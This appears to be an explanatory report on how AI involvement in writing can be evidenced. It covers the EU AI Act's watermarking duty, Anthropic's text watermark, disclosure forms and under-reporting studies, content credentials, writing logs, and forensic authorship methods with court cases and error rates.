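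Anthropic has opened its text detector in a private preview to organisations such as regulators, law enforcement, news media, fact-checkers, independent researchers and educational institutions, and to some companies that need to check their own Claude output to comply with the law. A university might therefore be able to test a student's essay, but Marta's client, an ordinary company checking a report it paid for, probably couldn't test hers. Marta couldn't use the preview to defend herself either. Even if she could, a negative result wouldn't prove much, because Claude's text may have no detectable mark if it is very short, heavily edited or mixed into other writing, according to Anthropic.

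### Article 50 and the exception for light editing

Anthropic introduced its watermark to comply with Article 50 of the EU AI Act, which has required providers of new AI systems to mark their output since 2 August 2026. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) reports that systems already on the market by then had until 2 December 2026 to comply, and that fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) say that providers don't have to go back and mark output from before 2 August.

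Providers can use a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply. The code requires more than one type of mark for most kinds of content, but the law firm Freshfields explains that a watermark alone is enough for free-form text, which can't carry metadata. Freshfields adds that the requirement applies only to text longer than 200 tokens, or about 150 words. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) reports that Kalina Bontcheva, who co-chaired the drafting of the code, explained this threshold by saying that watermarking reduces quality only in very short texts and that the drafters had consulted major providers. The threshold also leaves out texts that would be hard to test reliably. A provider that followed only this minimum could leave a paragraph-length answer unmarked, even if the user then pasted it into a longer report.

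The exception for standard editing, such as correcting grammar, also covers systems that can both write and proofread. The European Commission writes that providers don't have to mark texts that such systems alter only in minor ways.

However, it doesn't require them to, and Anthropic watermarks all text from its supported models. Otherwise, Anthropic would have to decide for each request whether an edit was minor enough to qualify, which requires a case-by-case assessment under the Commission's test. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) warns that communications teams could put an AI signature on their own press releases by having Claude clean them up. That may happen with heavier editing, but if Claude only corrected the grammar, the watermark would usually be too weak to detect.

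The legal and technical boundaries differ for translation. According to the law firm Covington, an earlier draft of the guidelines treated AI translation as a substantial change that providers had to mark. The final version lists it among the exceptions because the meaning stays the same. Claude's translations carry a watermark anyway, because Claude chooses the words. A university that treated a detected watermark as evidence of more than standard editing would therefore misjudge students who wrote their own essays and had Claude translate them.

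Light AI edits rarely leave a detectable watermark, which suits a rule that allows copy-editing but not AI writing. Someone enforcing a complete ban on AI would miss these edits, and the exception means that providers have no duty to make them easier to detect.

The guidelines are more demanding about detection. The Commission writes that a provider must give people who may be exposed to the content a way to detect it, and that the results should be readable by humans. It prefers a shared public standard that people can run on their own devices, but lets providers use their own detectors until one exists. Anthropic describes its private preview as consistent with its commitments under the code, but access is much narrower than the guidelines envisage. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can authoritatively interpret the Act.

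China relies more on labels that people can see. Its *Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content*, in force since September 2025, require services to put a visible notice in or around generated text and to record its origin in the file's metadata. The measures encourage watermarks but don't require them. Readers can see the notice without a key, but Jonas could delete it in seconds, and pasting the text into a new document would leave the metadata behind.

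The Chinese rules also let a provider supply text without the visible notice if the user asks for it and accepts responsibility for labelling. The provider must then keep a log, including who received the text, for at least six months. By contrast, under the European guidelines, marking and detection should not involve processing information about a text's creator, and Anthropic's watermark contains nothing that identifies the user or the conversation. A Chinese provider's log could therefore help establish that Jonas requested a report from a model, while a European watermark could show only that the model had probably produced some of the report's words.

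## Declarations, content credentials and writing logs

Detectors and watermark tests work from the finished text, but people can also keep evidence of how they made a work. The weakest kind is a declaration, in which the author states what AI did. Signed metadata is stronger because it ties a statement to a particular signer and an unaltered file. A writing log is usually stronger still, because software records events as they happen, so nobody has to remember or describe them.

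### What declaration forms ask

On the simplest forms, authors state only whether they used AI. Better forms also require them to state what they used it for. ICLR requires authors to disclose their AI use in both the submission form and a separate section of the paper. In the template for that section, they list the tasks that AI helped with, the important tasks for which they didn't use it, and how they checked the results. An author who used AI to form a hypothesis would notice, when filling in the second list, that they can't honestly include that task.

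The MixDetect paper includes a disclosure written for ICLR's 2027 policy. Bao and colleagues say that AI helped them implement methods, translate, clean data, make figures and edit the manuscript, but that they didn't use it to develop hypotheses or methodology, or to interpret results. A detector couldn't provide this information, since most of these tasks leave no trace in the prose, but readers have no evidence for it beyond the statement itself.

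Some authors disclose much heavier use. In *AI and the research assistant*, the economist Fourie (2026) credits Google's Gemini 4 Argon with drafting the text, Claude Fable with coordinating the revision and editing, and GPT-6 Astra with helping with the code and documentary checks.

*From Policing Provenance to Designing for Evidence* (2026) found that some universities accept a general statement of AI use, while others want a list of every tool and its purpose. A few, including the University of Toronto, ask for an appendix of prompts and outputs, which is closer to a log than a declaration.

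The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright Registration Guidance* (2023) requires people registering a copyright in the United States to disclose AI-generated material. They describe what a person contributed and exclude what a model generated, unless that part is trivial. The Office's *Application Process for Registration of Works with Artificial Intelligence-Generated Content* (2023) says applicants should ask whether the AI material would qualify for copyright if a person had made it. For example, if someone draws a car and a deer and a model adds the forest behind them, they should disclose the forest. They needn't mention a model that only sharpens the picture.

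This test is about expression, so if Jonas took an argument from a model and wrote it up entirely in his own words, he would probably have nothing to exclude. A client might still care a great deal about where the argument came from.

The Copyright Office generally relies on what applicants tell it. It registered the comic book *Zarya of the Dawn* as a human work, and asked questions only after the applicant announced on social media that they had registered their AI artwork. It then cancelled the registration and issued a new one that excluded the individual images. A court can disregard a registration if the applicant knowingly gave false information that affected the outcome.

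Honest applicants usually lose little, because the U.S. Copyright Office can still register the human part. In the Office's *US Reply Brief and Cross Motion for Summary Judgment*, filed in January 2026, government lawyers argued that a man who had made an image with Midjourney could probably have registered it if he had disclaimed the parts he didn't create. In *Testimony of Shira Perlmutter* (2026), the head of the Office reported more than 7,000 registrations with disclaimed AI material. The Office receives about half a million applications a year, so these registrations make up under 0.5% of the applications since its 2023 guidance. Nobody knows how many other applicants should have disclosed AI material.

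### Declared use and detected use

Researchers have tried to measure how often authors fail to declare AI use by comparing declarations with signs of AI in the text. *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge* (He and Bu, 2025) covers 5,114 journals. About 70% had an AI policy, and nearly all of these policies required authors to disclose AI use. Signs of AI writing grew about as fast in journals with a policy as in those without one. He and Bu found 76 papers that disclosed AI writing help among 75,172 full papers published since 2023.

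He and Bu put under-reporting in early 2025 at about 40 to 1. This ratio divides the estimated proportion of AI content by the share of papers with a disclosure. It doesn't show how many authors broke a rule, because they couldn't separate polishing from generation, and many publishers don't require authors to disclose polishing. *Estimating the prevalence of LLM-assisted text in scholarly writing* (2025) describes a general consensus among publishers in mid-2025 that authors needn't disclose stylistic copy-editing.

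Other studies found very different disclosure rates. *Rising Prevalence of Detected AI-Generated Text in Medical Literature* (Wolfrath, Patel and colleagues, 2026) examined the medical journal *JAMA Network Open*. *What Changed in Engineering Writing After Generative AI Chat Assistants* (Cokyasar, 2026) sampled engineering articles. *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (Mohapatra and Pruthi, 2026) collected 13,867 disclosures from two computer science conferences, ICLR and EMNLP.

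| Study | Texts | Use counted | Share disclosing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| He and Bu | Journal papers since 2023 | Writing help | 0.1% |
| Wolfrath and colleagues | *JAMA Network Open*, January 2022 to March 2025 | Writing help | 0.2% |
| Cokyasar | Engineering articles, 2025 | Writing help | 3.7% |
| Fourie | Economics working papers, July to October 2026 | Any use | about 20% |
| Mohapatra and Pruthi | Papers accepted at EMNLP 2025 | Any use | 40% |
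| Mohapatra and Pruthi | Papers submitted to ICLR 2026 | Any use | 64% |

The fields and years differ, and computer scientists may use AI more. But how a venue asks about AI use also seems to affect how many authors disclose it. EMNLP had a checklist where authors could disclose AI use, and ICLR encouraged them to add a separate section. In Cokyasar's sample, four in five disclosures came from a single publisher, though no publisher accounts for much more than 40% of the articles in the collection he sampled from.

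Declarations and detectors often pick out different papers. Wolfrath and colleagues ran the detector Originality.ai on 7,251 articles. It flagged 195, of which only 6 disclosed AI writing help. Only 15 of all the articles disclosed such help, and the detector missed the other 9, perhaps because AI had written less than 10% of their text, the minimum the detector was designed to flag. Fourie got a similar result with a different detector. About one in eight flagged papers disclosed AI use, and about one in seven papers that disclosed it was flagged, only modestly more overlap than expected by chance.

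Not every mismatch is concealment. About four in five of the disclosures that Fourie could assess mentioned tasks such as coding, data work or literature searches, which needn't affect the prose of an introduction. Some mismatches are detector errors. In some months before ChatGPT's release, Originality.ai flagged up to 2.2% of the medical articles.

The evidence of under-reporting is stronger where a publisher requires disclosure and the detector makes few errors. *Quantifying and Assessing the Use of Generative AI by Authors and Reviewers* (Evanko and Di Natale) found signs of AI in 23% of the abstracts submitted to ten American Association for Cancer Research journals in 2024, compared with 0.22% of those submitted before ChatGPT. Yet fewer than a quarter of authors disclosed their AI use, according to a *Nature* report quoted in *AI Tool Detects LLM-Generated Text in Research Papers and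 Peer Reviews* (Price, 2025). Evanko and Di Natale couldn't tell whether AI had been used to generate, translate or edit the text, so even this gap doesn't show how much serious AI use went unreported.

In a 2025 survey by the publisher Springer Nature, researchers reported leaving about half of their AI use undisclosed. Early-career researchers and PhD students reported leaving more than three-quarters undisclosed.

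### What people leave out, and why

People who declare AI use mostly mention editing. It appeared in 96.5% of the ICLR disclosures, while only 2.1% mentioned generating synthetic data. Mohapatra and Pruthi also surveyed 109 computer scientists, who thought that authors rarely need to disclose editing but usually should disclose AI-generated data or hypotheses. Respondents wanted disclosure more when the human had done less. Editing may dominate the disclosures because it is the most common use, or because it is the easiest to admit.

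Ninety-five ICLR submissions that didn't share authors included, word for word, the same statement that a model had only refined the language and had played no part in the ideas, methods or experiments. Mohapatra and Pruthi ran the statement through the detector Pangram, which flagged it as AI-generated. The statement could still be true of all 95 papers, but it gives a reader almost no information about any one of them.

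In a study at King's Business School in London, 74% of students left a mandatory AI declaration blank (*Structuring Transparency*, 2026). In interviews, students mentioned fear of academic consequences, unclear guidelines, uneven enforcement and what their peers were doing. Some felt that filling in the form was like admitting to plagiarism.

Authors might worry that disclosing AI use will lower their chances with reviewers. *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026) found that AI reviewers did not penalise the disclosure of AI assistance. Some of them penalised the disclosure that an AI agent had run the experiments under the authors' review, and all of them penalised the disclosure that AI had done all the work. If human reviewers react the same way, authors who relied most on AI have the strongest incentive to understate its role.

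A more detailed form wouldn't remove that incentive. Editors in *Generative AI in Publishing* (2026) discussed asking authors for the tool, version, date, purpose and affected content. One pointed out that trying several models and keeping the preferred output can bias statistical conclusions, so authors should disclose all the models they tried as well as the output they kept. These details would help readers interpret an honest account, but they could also be false.

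### Content credentials and what a signature proves

For images, audio and video, software can record an edit automatically and sign the record. The main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group whose founders include Adobe, Microsoft and the BBC. People usually call these records content credentials.

Suppose Marta uses a camera that supports the standard to photograph the company's warehouse for her report. The camera attaches a manifest, a list of statements about the file, such as how and when the camera captured it. The manifest also contains a hash, a short code computed from the file's contents that would almost certainly change if anyone altered them. The camera then signs the manifest with a secret key, and a certificate links that key to its owner, such as the camera's manufacturer.

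If Marta later uses AI to remove a parked van from the photo, her editing program can add a second manifest that lists the original photo as an ingredient, describes the edit and includes a hash of the new version. The program signs this manifest with its own key. Anyone with suitable software can then check the signatures and follow the chain back to the camera.

The manifest can also record what kind of process produced the file, using labels from the International Press Telecommunications Council, which sets technical standards for news organisations. Four of these labels are particularly relevant here.

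| Label | Meaning |
|---|---|
| trainedAlgorithmicMedia | A generative model created the media |
| compositeWithTrainedAlgorithmicMedia | Someone used generative AI to change part of existing media |
| compositeSynthetic | The media combines several elements, at least one of them synthetic |
| algorithmicallyEnhanced | An algorithm made minor corrections, such as reducing noise |

These labels are much more useful than a yes-or-no answer, but they don't measure how much AI was involved. Marta's photo would get the second label whether she removed a van or replaced most of the warehouse.

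A valid signature proves only that someone with the key made these statements about the file and that the file hasn't changed since. A checker still has to trust that the signer's statements are true, and the signer is often the company that made the camera or software rather than the person who used it. A missing credential proves very little, because most files have never had one, many websites remove metadata from uploads, and a screenshot creates a new file without the old manifest.

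The standard is less useful for text. A PDF can carry a manifest, but plain text has no separate place for metadata, so recent versions of the C2PA specification store the manifest as invisible characters in the text itself. Retyping the text removes these characters, as does some software, and an excerpt doesn't match the hash of the whole text.

Even an intact signature on Marta's PDF might show only which program exported the file and that nobody has altered it since. To learn how the text was written, her client would need a record from the program she wrote it in.

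### Version histories and keystroke logs

Word processors such as Google Docs save earlier versions of a document, usually with the time of each change and the account that made it. If Marta wrote her draft there and then pasted in a model's polished version, the client could compare the two and see which words changed, whereas MixDetect has to estimate that from the final text. The comparison would also show deletions, such as a "not" that the model had cut from her recommendation.

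A version history doesn't show whether the author typed or pasted a paragraph that appears between two saved versions. A keystroke log helps distinguish the two by recording each key press and its time. Grammarly Authorship, a tool that writers can switch on before they start, tracks which passages they typed, pasted or produced with AI, and can replay how the document was written.

Logs like these could distinguish Marta's work from Jonas's far better than any detector in the experiments above. Her log would show notes and rough English, then a polished version with the same content, while his would show a finished report arriving in one block, then small edits. Drafts and version histories have decided some real disputes over suspected AI use.

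A log can establish who wrote a report only if the relevant work happened inside the recorded tool. If Marta had written her first draft in another program and had the model polish it there, her log would look like Jonas's, because the whole report would appear at once. The log would be accurate, but the client would still need the earlier draft to learn who wrote the report.

### Telling composing from copying

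A log that contains only typing doesn't show that the person composed the text, since people can type out text that already exists. Researchers have therefore tested whether timing and revision can distinguish composing from copying. *Test Security in Remote Testing Age* (2024) explains the idea with a model that divides writing into proposing ideas, putting them into words, typing them and evaluating the result. Someone copying a text mostly types, so they should pause and revise differently from someone composing one.

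Condrey (2026), in *Detecting Cognitive Signatures in Typing Behavior for Non-Intrusive Authorship Verification*, measured whether people type more slowly where the content is more complex. The rank correlation (ρ) between the complexity of each stretch of text and the time between key presses was between 0.35 and 0.55 for composing and below 0.15 for copying. For example, someone working out how a lease affects a company's value might hesitate before writing that clause, but someone copying the clause doesn't have to work that out.

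Condrey, who is affiliated with the company Writerslogic, then trained a simple classifier on seven keystroke features. He used data from 4,971 writers and tested the classifier only on writers left out of its training data. It had an AUROC of 0.83.

That is useful evidence, but it isn't accurate enough to justify accusing individuals. If both groups' scores were normally distributed with the same spread, a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of composers would catch only about 16% of copiers.

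Other experiments had better results. *Test Security in Remote Testing Age* cites a controlled experiment by Zhang, Deane and Hao in which a classifier distinguished copied from original writing with over 95% accuracy. In a later study using data from large-scale assessments, accuracy could exceed 90%.

Even these rates could produce many false accusations when copying is rare. Suppose 50 of 1,000 test takers copy their essays, and a classifier correctly labels 95% of the copiers and 95% of the honest writers. It would flag about 48 people from each group. At 90% accuracy, it would flag 45 copiers and 95 honest writers, so about two-thirds of its flags would be wrong.

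Better timing measurements still wouldn't show where an idea came from. If Jonas read a model's analysis, closed it and explained the argument in his own words, he would still choose his words, pause and revise. A classifier that labelled his typing as composing would be right, even though a model had supplied every point. A log also wouldn't show whether a person got an idea from a colleague, a book or a chatbot on another device, unless the logging tool recorded that too.

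### Records of AI-written code

Programmers have long kept this kind of record. Most use Git, a system that stores each set of changes as a commit with a date, a named author and a message. Some coding agents, including Anthropic's Claude Code, can name the model as co-author in a line of the commit message. Git can also show which commit last changed each line of a program.

The co-author line covers the whole commit, so it looks the same whether the model wrote one of 300 new lines or all of them. If a programmer reformats a file that a model wrote, Git's line-by-line history may attribute every reformatted line to the programmer. Agent Trace, a format that the makers of the Cursor code editor proposed in 2026, addresses the co-author line's lack of detail by labelling ranges of lines as human, AI, mixed or unknown.

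These records matter more for code than for prose because the EU's marking duty doesn't cover source code and watermarks in code tend to be weak. Records for code can also be more complete, because a coding agent that edits files directly can log the programmer's instructions along with each change it makes. A reviewer can then see whether the programmer asked for a specific correction or an entire feature. But the programmer may have planned that feature with a different model, and their name on the commit doesn't show that they read the code before accepting it.

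### Privacy and the burden on honest writers

A complete log can reveal far more than an institution needs. It may contain sentences the writer deleted, the hours they worked and confidential material from their notes. Marta's log might include details of the company's accounts that she deliberately left out of the report. To limit what it reveals, Condrey's system collects only timing data. Typing rhythm can also help identify a person, so the system rounds the timings to the nearest 5 milliseconds.

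Declarations can also reveal private information. Authors who disclose that AI translated their paper may reveal to reviewers that English isn't their first language. Mohapatra and Pruthi suggest keeping disclosures about language help hidden during review. They also think declarations can help honest authors, who can point to their earlier statement if a detector flags their work.

Logs protect only people who started them in time. Someone who dictates, drafts on paper or switches between programs may have done all the work and still have a patchy record. If institutions treat a missing log as suspicious, everyone has to record themselves in case someone accuses them later.

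Asking for one early draft is much less intrusive than the logged reviewing sessions at NeurIPS 2026. Under ICLR's *Policy on LLM use for writing reviews or meta reviews*, reviewers who use a model to write or edit any part of a review must also submit their own original assessment and their exchanges with the model. The organisers can then see whether the model added criticisms that weren't in the original. ICLR also suggests that these reviewers consider submitting their original assessment instead of using a model.

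## Authorship evidence in court: methods, cases and error rates

If Marta has no early draft or log to show her client, she may still have years of emails and reports. Courts used writing like this to settle authorship disputes long before chatbots existed. A forensic linguist usually compares a text with the writing of particular people, whereas an AI detector compares it with human and AI writing in general.

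### Turning habits into numbers

Stylometry measures habits of writing to infer who wrote a text. Very common words such as "the", "of" and "but" are useful for this, because people need them whatever the subject and rarely choose them deliberately. The literary scholar John Burrows devised a measure, now known as Burrows's Delta, that compares how often two texts use such words. For each word, the analyst calculates a z-score, which is how many standard deviations the word's frequency in a text lies above or below its average in a reference collection. Delta is the average gap between the z-scores of texts A and B across n words:

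Delta = (1/n) Σ |zᵢ(A) − zᵢ(B)|

Suppose only Marta or Jonas could have written an unsigned memo. "The" makes up 6% of the memo's words. The average is 5.5%, with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point, so the z-score for "the" is 0.5. The table gives invented z-scores for three words.

| Text | "the" | "of" | "but" | Delta from the memo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memo | 0.5 | −1.0 | 1.2 | |
| Marta's known writing | 0.7 | −0.8 | 0.9 | 0.23 |
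| Jonas's known writing | −0.4 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 1.20 |

The memo is much closer to Marta's writing. Real analyses use a hundred words or more, but the method always finds a closest candidate, even if none of them wrote the text.

Other methods count short sequences of characters, such as "wal", "alk", "lke" and "ked" in "walked". These sequences reflect spelling, word endings and punctuation, but also the topic. Two reports about warehouses will share many sequences even if different people wrote them.

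### The likelihood ratio

An analyst also has to explain how strongly a similarity supports one account over another. *Grammar as a Behavioral Biometric* (2024) describes the likelihood-ratio framework, now widely accepted in forensic science, which compares two hypotheses:

posterior odds = prior odds × P(E | H₁) / P(E | H₂)

Here E is the evidence, and the fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio.

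Suppose that ten people, including Marta, could have written the memo, and no other evidence distinguishes them. The prior odds that she wrote it are 1 to 9. The memo contains "whilst", which appears in 80% of her memos and 20% of the others' memos. The likelihood ratio is 0.8/0.2 = 4, so the odds become 4 to 9. The probability that Marta wrote the memo rises from 10% to about 31%, so someone else probably wrote it.

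A second, independent habit with a likelihood ratio of 5 would raise the combined ratio to 20 and the probability to 69%. But if both habits came from going to school in Britain, multiplying the ratios would count much of the same evidence twice. The expert's job is to estimate the likelihood ratio, not the prior odds, which depend on other evidence, such as who had access to the office printer.

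According to Wright, the usual task is to judge whether a disputed text is consistent with the known style of one or more suspects. Coulthard, a linguist who worked on many of the best-known British cases, says in his lecture *… and then …* that there are usually fewer than a dozen candidates, and often only two. He rejects the idea of a linguistic fingerprint, because even a large sample of someone's writing contains only part of their language.

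Marta's client, by contrast, may already know that both Marta and a model contributed. The competing hypotheses are then two ways of dividing the work, and both predict a mixture of her habits and the model's. A phrase that is equally likely whether the model polished her draft or she edited the model's has a likelihood ratio of 1, so even fifty such phrases wouldn't help the client decide between them.

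### The Derek Bentley statement

The Derek Bentley case is closer to the problem of mixed text, because it concerned how much the police had contributed to a statement presented as Bentley's own words. In November 1952, Bentley, aged 19, and Christopher Craig, aged 16, tried to burgle a warehouse in Croydon. Craig shot and killed a policeman about 15 minutes after another officer had arrested Bentley. A jury convicted both of murder. Craig was too young for the death penalty, but the state hanged Bentley in January 1953.

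The prosecution had to show that Bentley knew Craig had a gun. His statement contained the sentence "I did not know he was going to use the gun" at a point in the story before anyone had fired. The judge told the jury that "the gun", rather than "a gun", implied that Bentley already knew about it. Three officers swore that he had dictated the statement unaided. Bentley, who was almost illiterate, said that the police had asked him questions and turned some of his answers into a monologue.

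Decades later, Coulthard noticed how often the statement used "then" to mean "next". He compared it with statements by police officers and ordinary witnesses, and with a large collection of spoken English.

| Text | Words | Uses of "then" | Uses per 1,000 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bentley's statement | 588 | 11 | 18.7 |
| Three police statements | 2,270 | 29 | 12.8 |
| Three witness statements | 930 | 1 | 1.1 |
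| Spoken English | 1.5 million | 3,164 | 2.1 |

The position of "then", after the subject, was also unusual. "I then" occurred three times in Bentley's statement and nine times in a single police statement of 980 words, but only nine times in the 1.5 million words of speech. When Bentley gave evidence in court, he put "then" before the subject, as in "and then we came back up".

Lancaster University's *Case notes* (2018) points out that the sets of statements were tiny, that the three officers might not have been typical, and that police might have altered the witnesses' statements too. However, small word counts alone can't plausibly explain the difference in the frequency of "then". The witnesses used it once in 930 words, so the true rate for ordinary witnesses could reasonably be as high as 6 per 1,000, which is a third of Bentley's rate. That calculation doesn't allow for variation between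 people, which three witnesses are too few to measure.

Coulthard also found denials that serve no purpose in the story. Bentley's statement mentions that Craig had said nothing up to a certain point, but Craig's silence never becomes relevant. People recounting events seldom mention what didn't happen unless the listener might have expected it. A police question would explain the denial, and Coulthard explains the sentence about the gun the same way. If an officer who knew about the shooting had asked about "the gun", Bentley's answer would not show what he had known beforehand.

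This analysis couldn't measure how much the police had contributed. In another murder case, a senior officer said he would ask, "Do you say on that Sunday you wore your shoes?" If the suspect answered yes, he would write, "On that Sunday I wore my shoes." Coulthard accepts that some sentences produced this way look just like real dictation. A few clear traces of police involvement can refute a claim that someone dictated a text entirely alone, but estimating the police's share would require knowing how many of their contributions left no trace.

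The Court of Appeal quashed Bentley's conviction in July 1998. According to *Let him have it* (Watson, 2016), the judges admitted expert evidence that the statement didn't fit other samples of Bentley's speech and contained phrases "redolent of police usage". They also ruled that the trial judge's summing-up had denied Bentley a fair trial. The CCRC, which investigates possible miscarriages of justice, had criticised the summing-up and obtained new psychiatric evidence before it referred the case. Coulthard describes the basis of the appeal as largely linguistic, but the summing-up was flawed enough that the appeal might have succeeded without his analysis.

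### Other disputed confessions

*R v Brown* (2002), in the Court of Appeal, concerned a similar dispute. Robert Brown, aged 19, had confessed to a 1977 murder. The police said he had dictated the confession, while he said he had answered "yes" to their questions. The CCRC asked Coulthard to analyse the confession, and the prosecution hired another linguist, Michael Hoey. The two experts eventually agreed that it was "more likely than not" that the confession came partly from answers to questions.

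The judges thought this would have supported Brown's account at his trial. They also had evidence that one of the officers was corrupt, and that a fibre on the victim's coat could have come from another man's sweater. They decided that the new evidence might reasonably have led the jury to a different verdict, and quashed the conviction. The linguists therefore only had to help raise a doubt. Someone who accuses a student or consultant of misusing AI has to prove it, and showing that misuse is "more likely than not" might not be enough.

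The confession also shared sentences with the police record of an earlier interview, which Brown said the police had invented. One was "I asked her if I could carry her bags". Coulthard searched Google and found 7,770 instances of the first six words, seven of the first seven words, and none of the whole sentence. He argued that such a match meant copying, because people rarely produce the same long string of words independently. A saved chatbot answer that matched several sentences in Jonas's report would be similarly strong evidence. A match between two consultants' reports would be harder to interpret, because both might have asked the same model.

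Coulthard's *A failed appeal* reproduces linguistic evidence that most of the linguists he consulted found compelling but the court in a 1996 case did not. The London Criminal Courts Solicitors' Association summarises the English ruling in *R v Robin Anthony Burton* (2002) as allowing linguists to give evidence to cast doubt on a disputed confession, but not to attack someone's credibility over the accuracy of their records.

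### The Unabomber and the Facebook emails

Between 1978 and 1995, the Unabomber sent bombs through the post in the United States. After *The Washington Post* published his 35,000-word manifesto, a reader told the FBI that it sounded like his brother. He particularly recognised the phrase "cool-headed logician". The FBI arrested the brother, Theodore Kaczynski, and found similarities between the manifesto and his other writing, including a 300-word article from a decade earlier.

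A linguist for the defence objected that anyone could use the words the texts had in common. She singled out 12 words and phrases, such as "clearly", "moreover" and "in practice". Coulthard reports that the FBI then searched the web and found about three million documents containing at least one of the 12. Only 69 contained all 12, and all of those were versions of the manifesto.

This showed that a combination of ordinary words can be rare, but not how often two different authors would share the combination, because a 35,000-word document is far more likely to contain all 12 than a typical web page is. A better comparison would have used other long arguments by educated writers.

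The Facebook case began when Paul Ceglia sued Mark Zuckerberg, claiming to own part of the company. His evidence included emails he attributed to Zuckerberg. Another episode of Lancaster University's *Case notes* (2018) explains that Ceglia had kept the emails as text in Word files without their headers, which made it harder to prove they were real.

Facebook's lawyers hired the linguist Gerald McMenamin. In *Declaration of Gerald R. McMenamin*, he compared 11 excerpts from the disputed emails with 35 emails known to be Zuckerberg's. He examined 11 features, found nine differences and two similarities, and concluded that Zuckerberg was probably not the author. The declaration supported a request to speed up the exchange of evidence, not a final judgment. Language Log's *High-stakes forensic linguistics* reports that the declaration raised eyebrows among other forensic linguists.

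Other evidence didn't depend on style. Fortune's *Facebook's revenge in court* (2012) describes a letter from a law firm that had considered representing Ceglia. The firm had examined his hard drives and concluded that the contract behind his claim was "fabricated".

The features McMenamin used included apostrophes, the spelling of "cannot", run-on sentences, and missing commas after clauses beginning with "if". A model asked to correct someone's English could change all of these without changing the ideas. An analyst who relied on them might conclude that Marta hadn't written her own report.

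### Error rates by length and topic

Error rates in authorship verification, which tests whether the same person wrote two texts, depend heavily on the material. *Assessing the Applicability of Authorship Verification Methods* (Halvani, Winter and Graner, 2019) tested 12 methods. Accuracy reached 72.7% on informal chats of 250 characters, so more than a quarter of those decisions were wrong. It exceeded 75% on scientific papers written about 15.6 years apart, which suggests that some writing habits last for years. But all 12 methods were vulnerable to changes of topic.

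PAN, a series of public competitions in text analysis, has tested verification methods for years. *Authorship Verification* (2016) describes a 2015 entry that had an AUROC of 0.76 in Dutch, the third-best result for that language, but 0.60 in English, not far above chance. Its creators suspected that the English texts differed more in topic and genre.

The 2020 and 2021 competitions used fan fiction (stories that fans write about existing characters) covering more than 4,000 topics. *Addressing Topic Leakage in Cross-Topic Evaluation for Authorship Verification* (2024) criticises tests like these for assuming that differently labelled topics don't overlap. For example, stories based on two different novels might both be about schools for wizards. A method could then appear to recognise style across topics when it was partly recognising the shared topic.

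Short texts are a particular problem because most threatening letters and suicide notes have fewer than 200 words, according to Coulthard. *Normalisation-Based Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Forensic Authorship Verification* (2026) tested texts of about 500 to 9,500 tokens from Avocado, a collection of company emails. It used a measure called C_llr, which penalises likelihood ratios (LR) that point in the wrong direction:

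C_llr = ½ [average of log₂(1 + 1/LR) for same-author pairs + average of log₂(1 + LR) for different-author pairs]

An expert who always gave a ratio of 1, which provides no information, would score 1. Lower scores are better, and a score above 1 means that the ratios are misleading overall. Confident errors raise the score sharply. A ratio of 100 in favour of common authorship adds 6.7 to the sum for different-author pairs if it is wrong, compared with only 0.014 to the sum for same-author pairs if it is right.

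Two new methods scored 0.04 and 0.05 with 9,500 tokens of both disputed and known writing. A more established method scored below 0.005 in some tests with at least 3,500 tokens of known writing. However, some combinations involving short texts scored above 1, which means a court would have been better off without the analysis. Marta's ten-page report is long enough for such methods to be useful in principle, but a disputed paragraph from it might be too short.

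More candidates also make errors more likely. *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (2026) tested whether software could match texts people had written without AI to other samples of their writing, with 81 possible authors for each text. The better of two versions ranked the true author in the top eight 83% of the time and first 45% of the time. Random guessing would rank the true author first about 1% of the time, so the software had found real differences in style.

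### What a court needs to know about a method

US federal judges assess expert evidence using criteria from *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals*, a 1993 Supreme Court decision. They consider whether researchers have tested the method, whether other specialists have reviewed it, how often it makes errors, what standards govern its use, and whether the relevant field generally accepts it. Judges weigh these factors, and a method need not satisfy all of them. *Modern Forensic Authorship Analysis as a Model for Valid Forensic Science*, a law review commentary, argues that testing and measured error rates are the best guarantees of reliability.

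An error rate is useful only if it was measured on cases similar to the disputed one. Grant (2022), in *The Idea of Progress in Forensic Authorship Analysis*, compares authorship analysis to working out what the weather was before records began. Analysts can't check the answer directly, so they have to test their method on cases with known answers that resemble the disputed case as closely as possible. An error rate for long, unedited emails wouldn't show how reliable the same method was on a short report that a language model had polished.

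Grant also describes how an investigation can bias an analyst. In 2004, London's anti-terrorism police asked him whether a suspect, Dhiren Barot, had written a document of about thirty pages. They told him Barot was a high-value terrorist whom they would have to release in forty hours unless they could prove it. Grant had worked on only two very small cases until then, and he now believes he had compromised the analysis before it began. An analyst who is told beforehand that a student has probably cheated could face a milder version of this pressure.

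### Co-authors and a heavy editor

Some experiments have come closer to measuring mixed authorship. Coulthard describes a 1996 test in which Eugene Winter and David Woolls tried to identify which of two authors had written which chapters of a late-Victorian novel. Working from the first 1,000 words of 11 chapters, they measured each extract's average sentence length and the proportion of words that appeared only once.

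Chapters 1, 3, 5 and 33 had similar scores, and chapters 2, 4 and 32 formed a second group. Chapters 28 to 31 scored between the two groups, so Winter and Woolls suggested that the authors had written those chapters together. One author's diary later confirmed this. Winter and Woolls also correctly matched chapters 2, 4 and 32 to another novel by the same author.

This is encouraging evidence that collaboration can leave a measurable trace, but the other chapters had provided samples of each author's separate style. Marta's client might have no sample of what the model would have written alone. Even with both samples, an intermediate score wouldn't show what percentage of the report the model wrote. Suppose Marta's sentences usually average 24 words, the model's average 16, and those in her new report average 20. The model might have written half the report or shortened sentences throughout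 it, or Marta might have written shorter sentences herself because this client asked for a simple report.

A single measure can also fail. Coulthard and Woolls tested the same two measures on extracts from a book Coulthard wrote with the linguist John Sinclair. Sentence length correctly identified who wrote each extract, but the vocabulary measure matched neither extract to either man. Coulthard then became self-conscious about his long sentences and started splitting them when he revised. He also reports that Tim Grant tested more than 170 proposed markers of authorship and found most inadequate.

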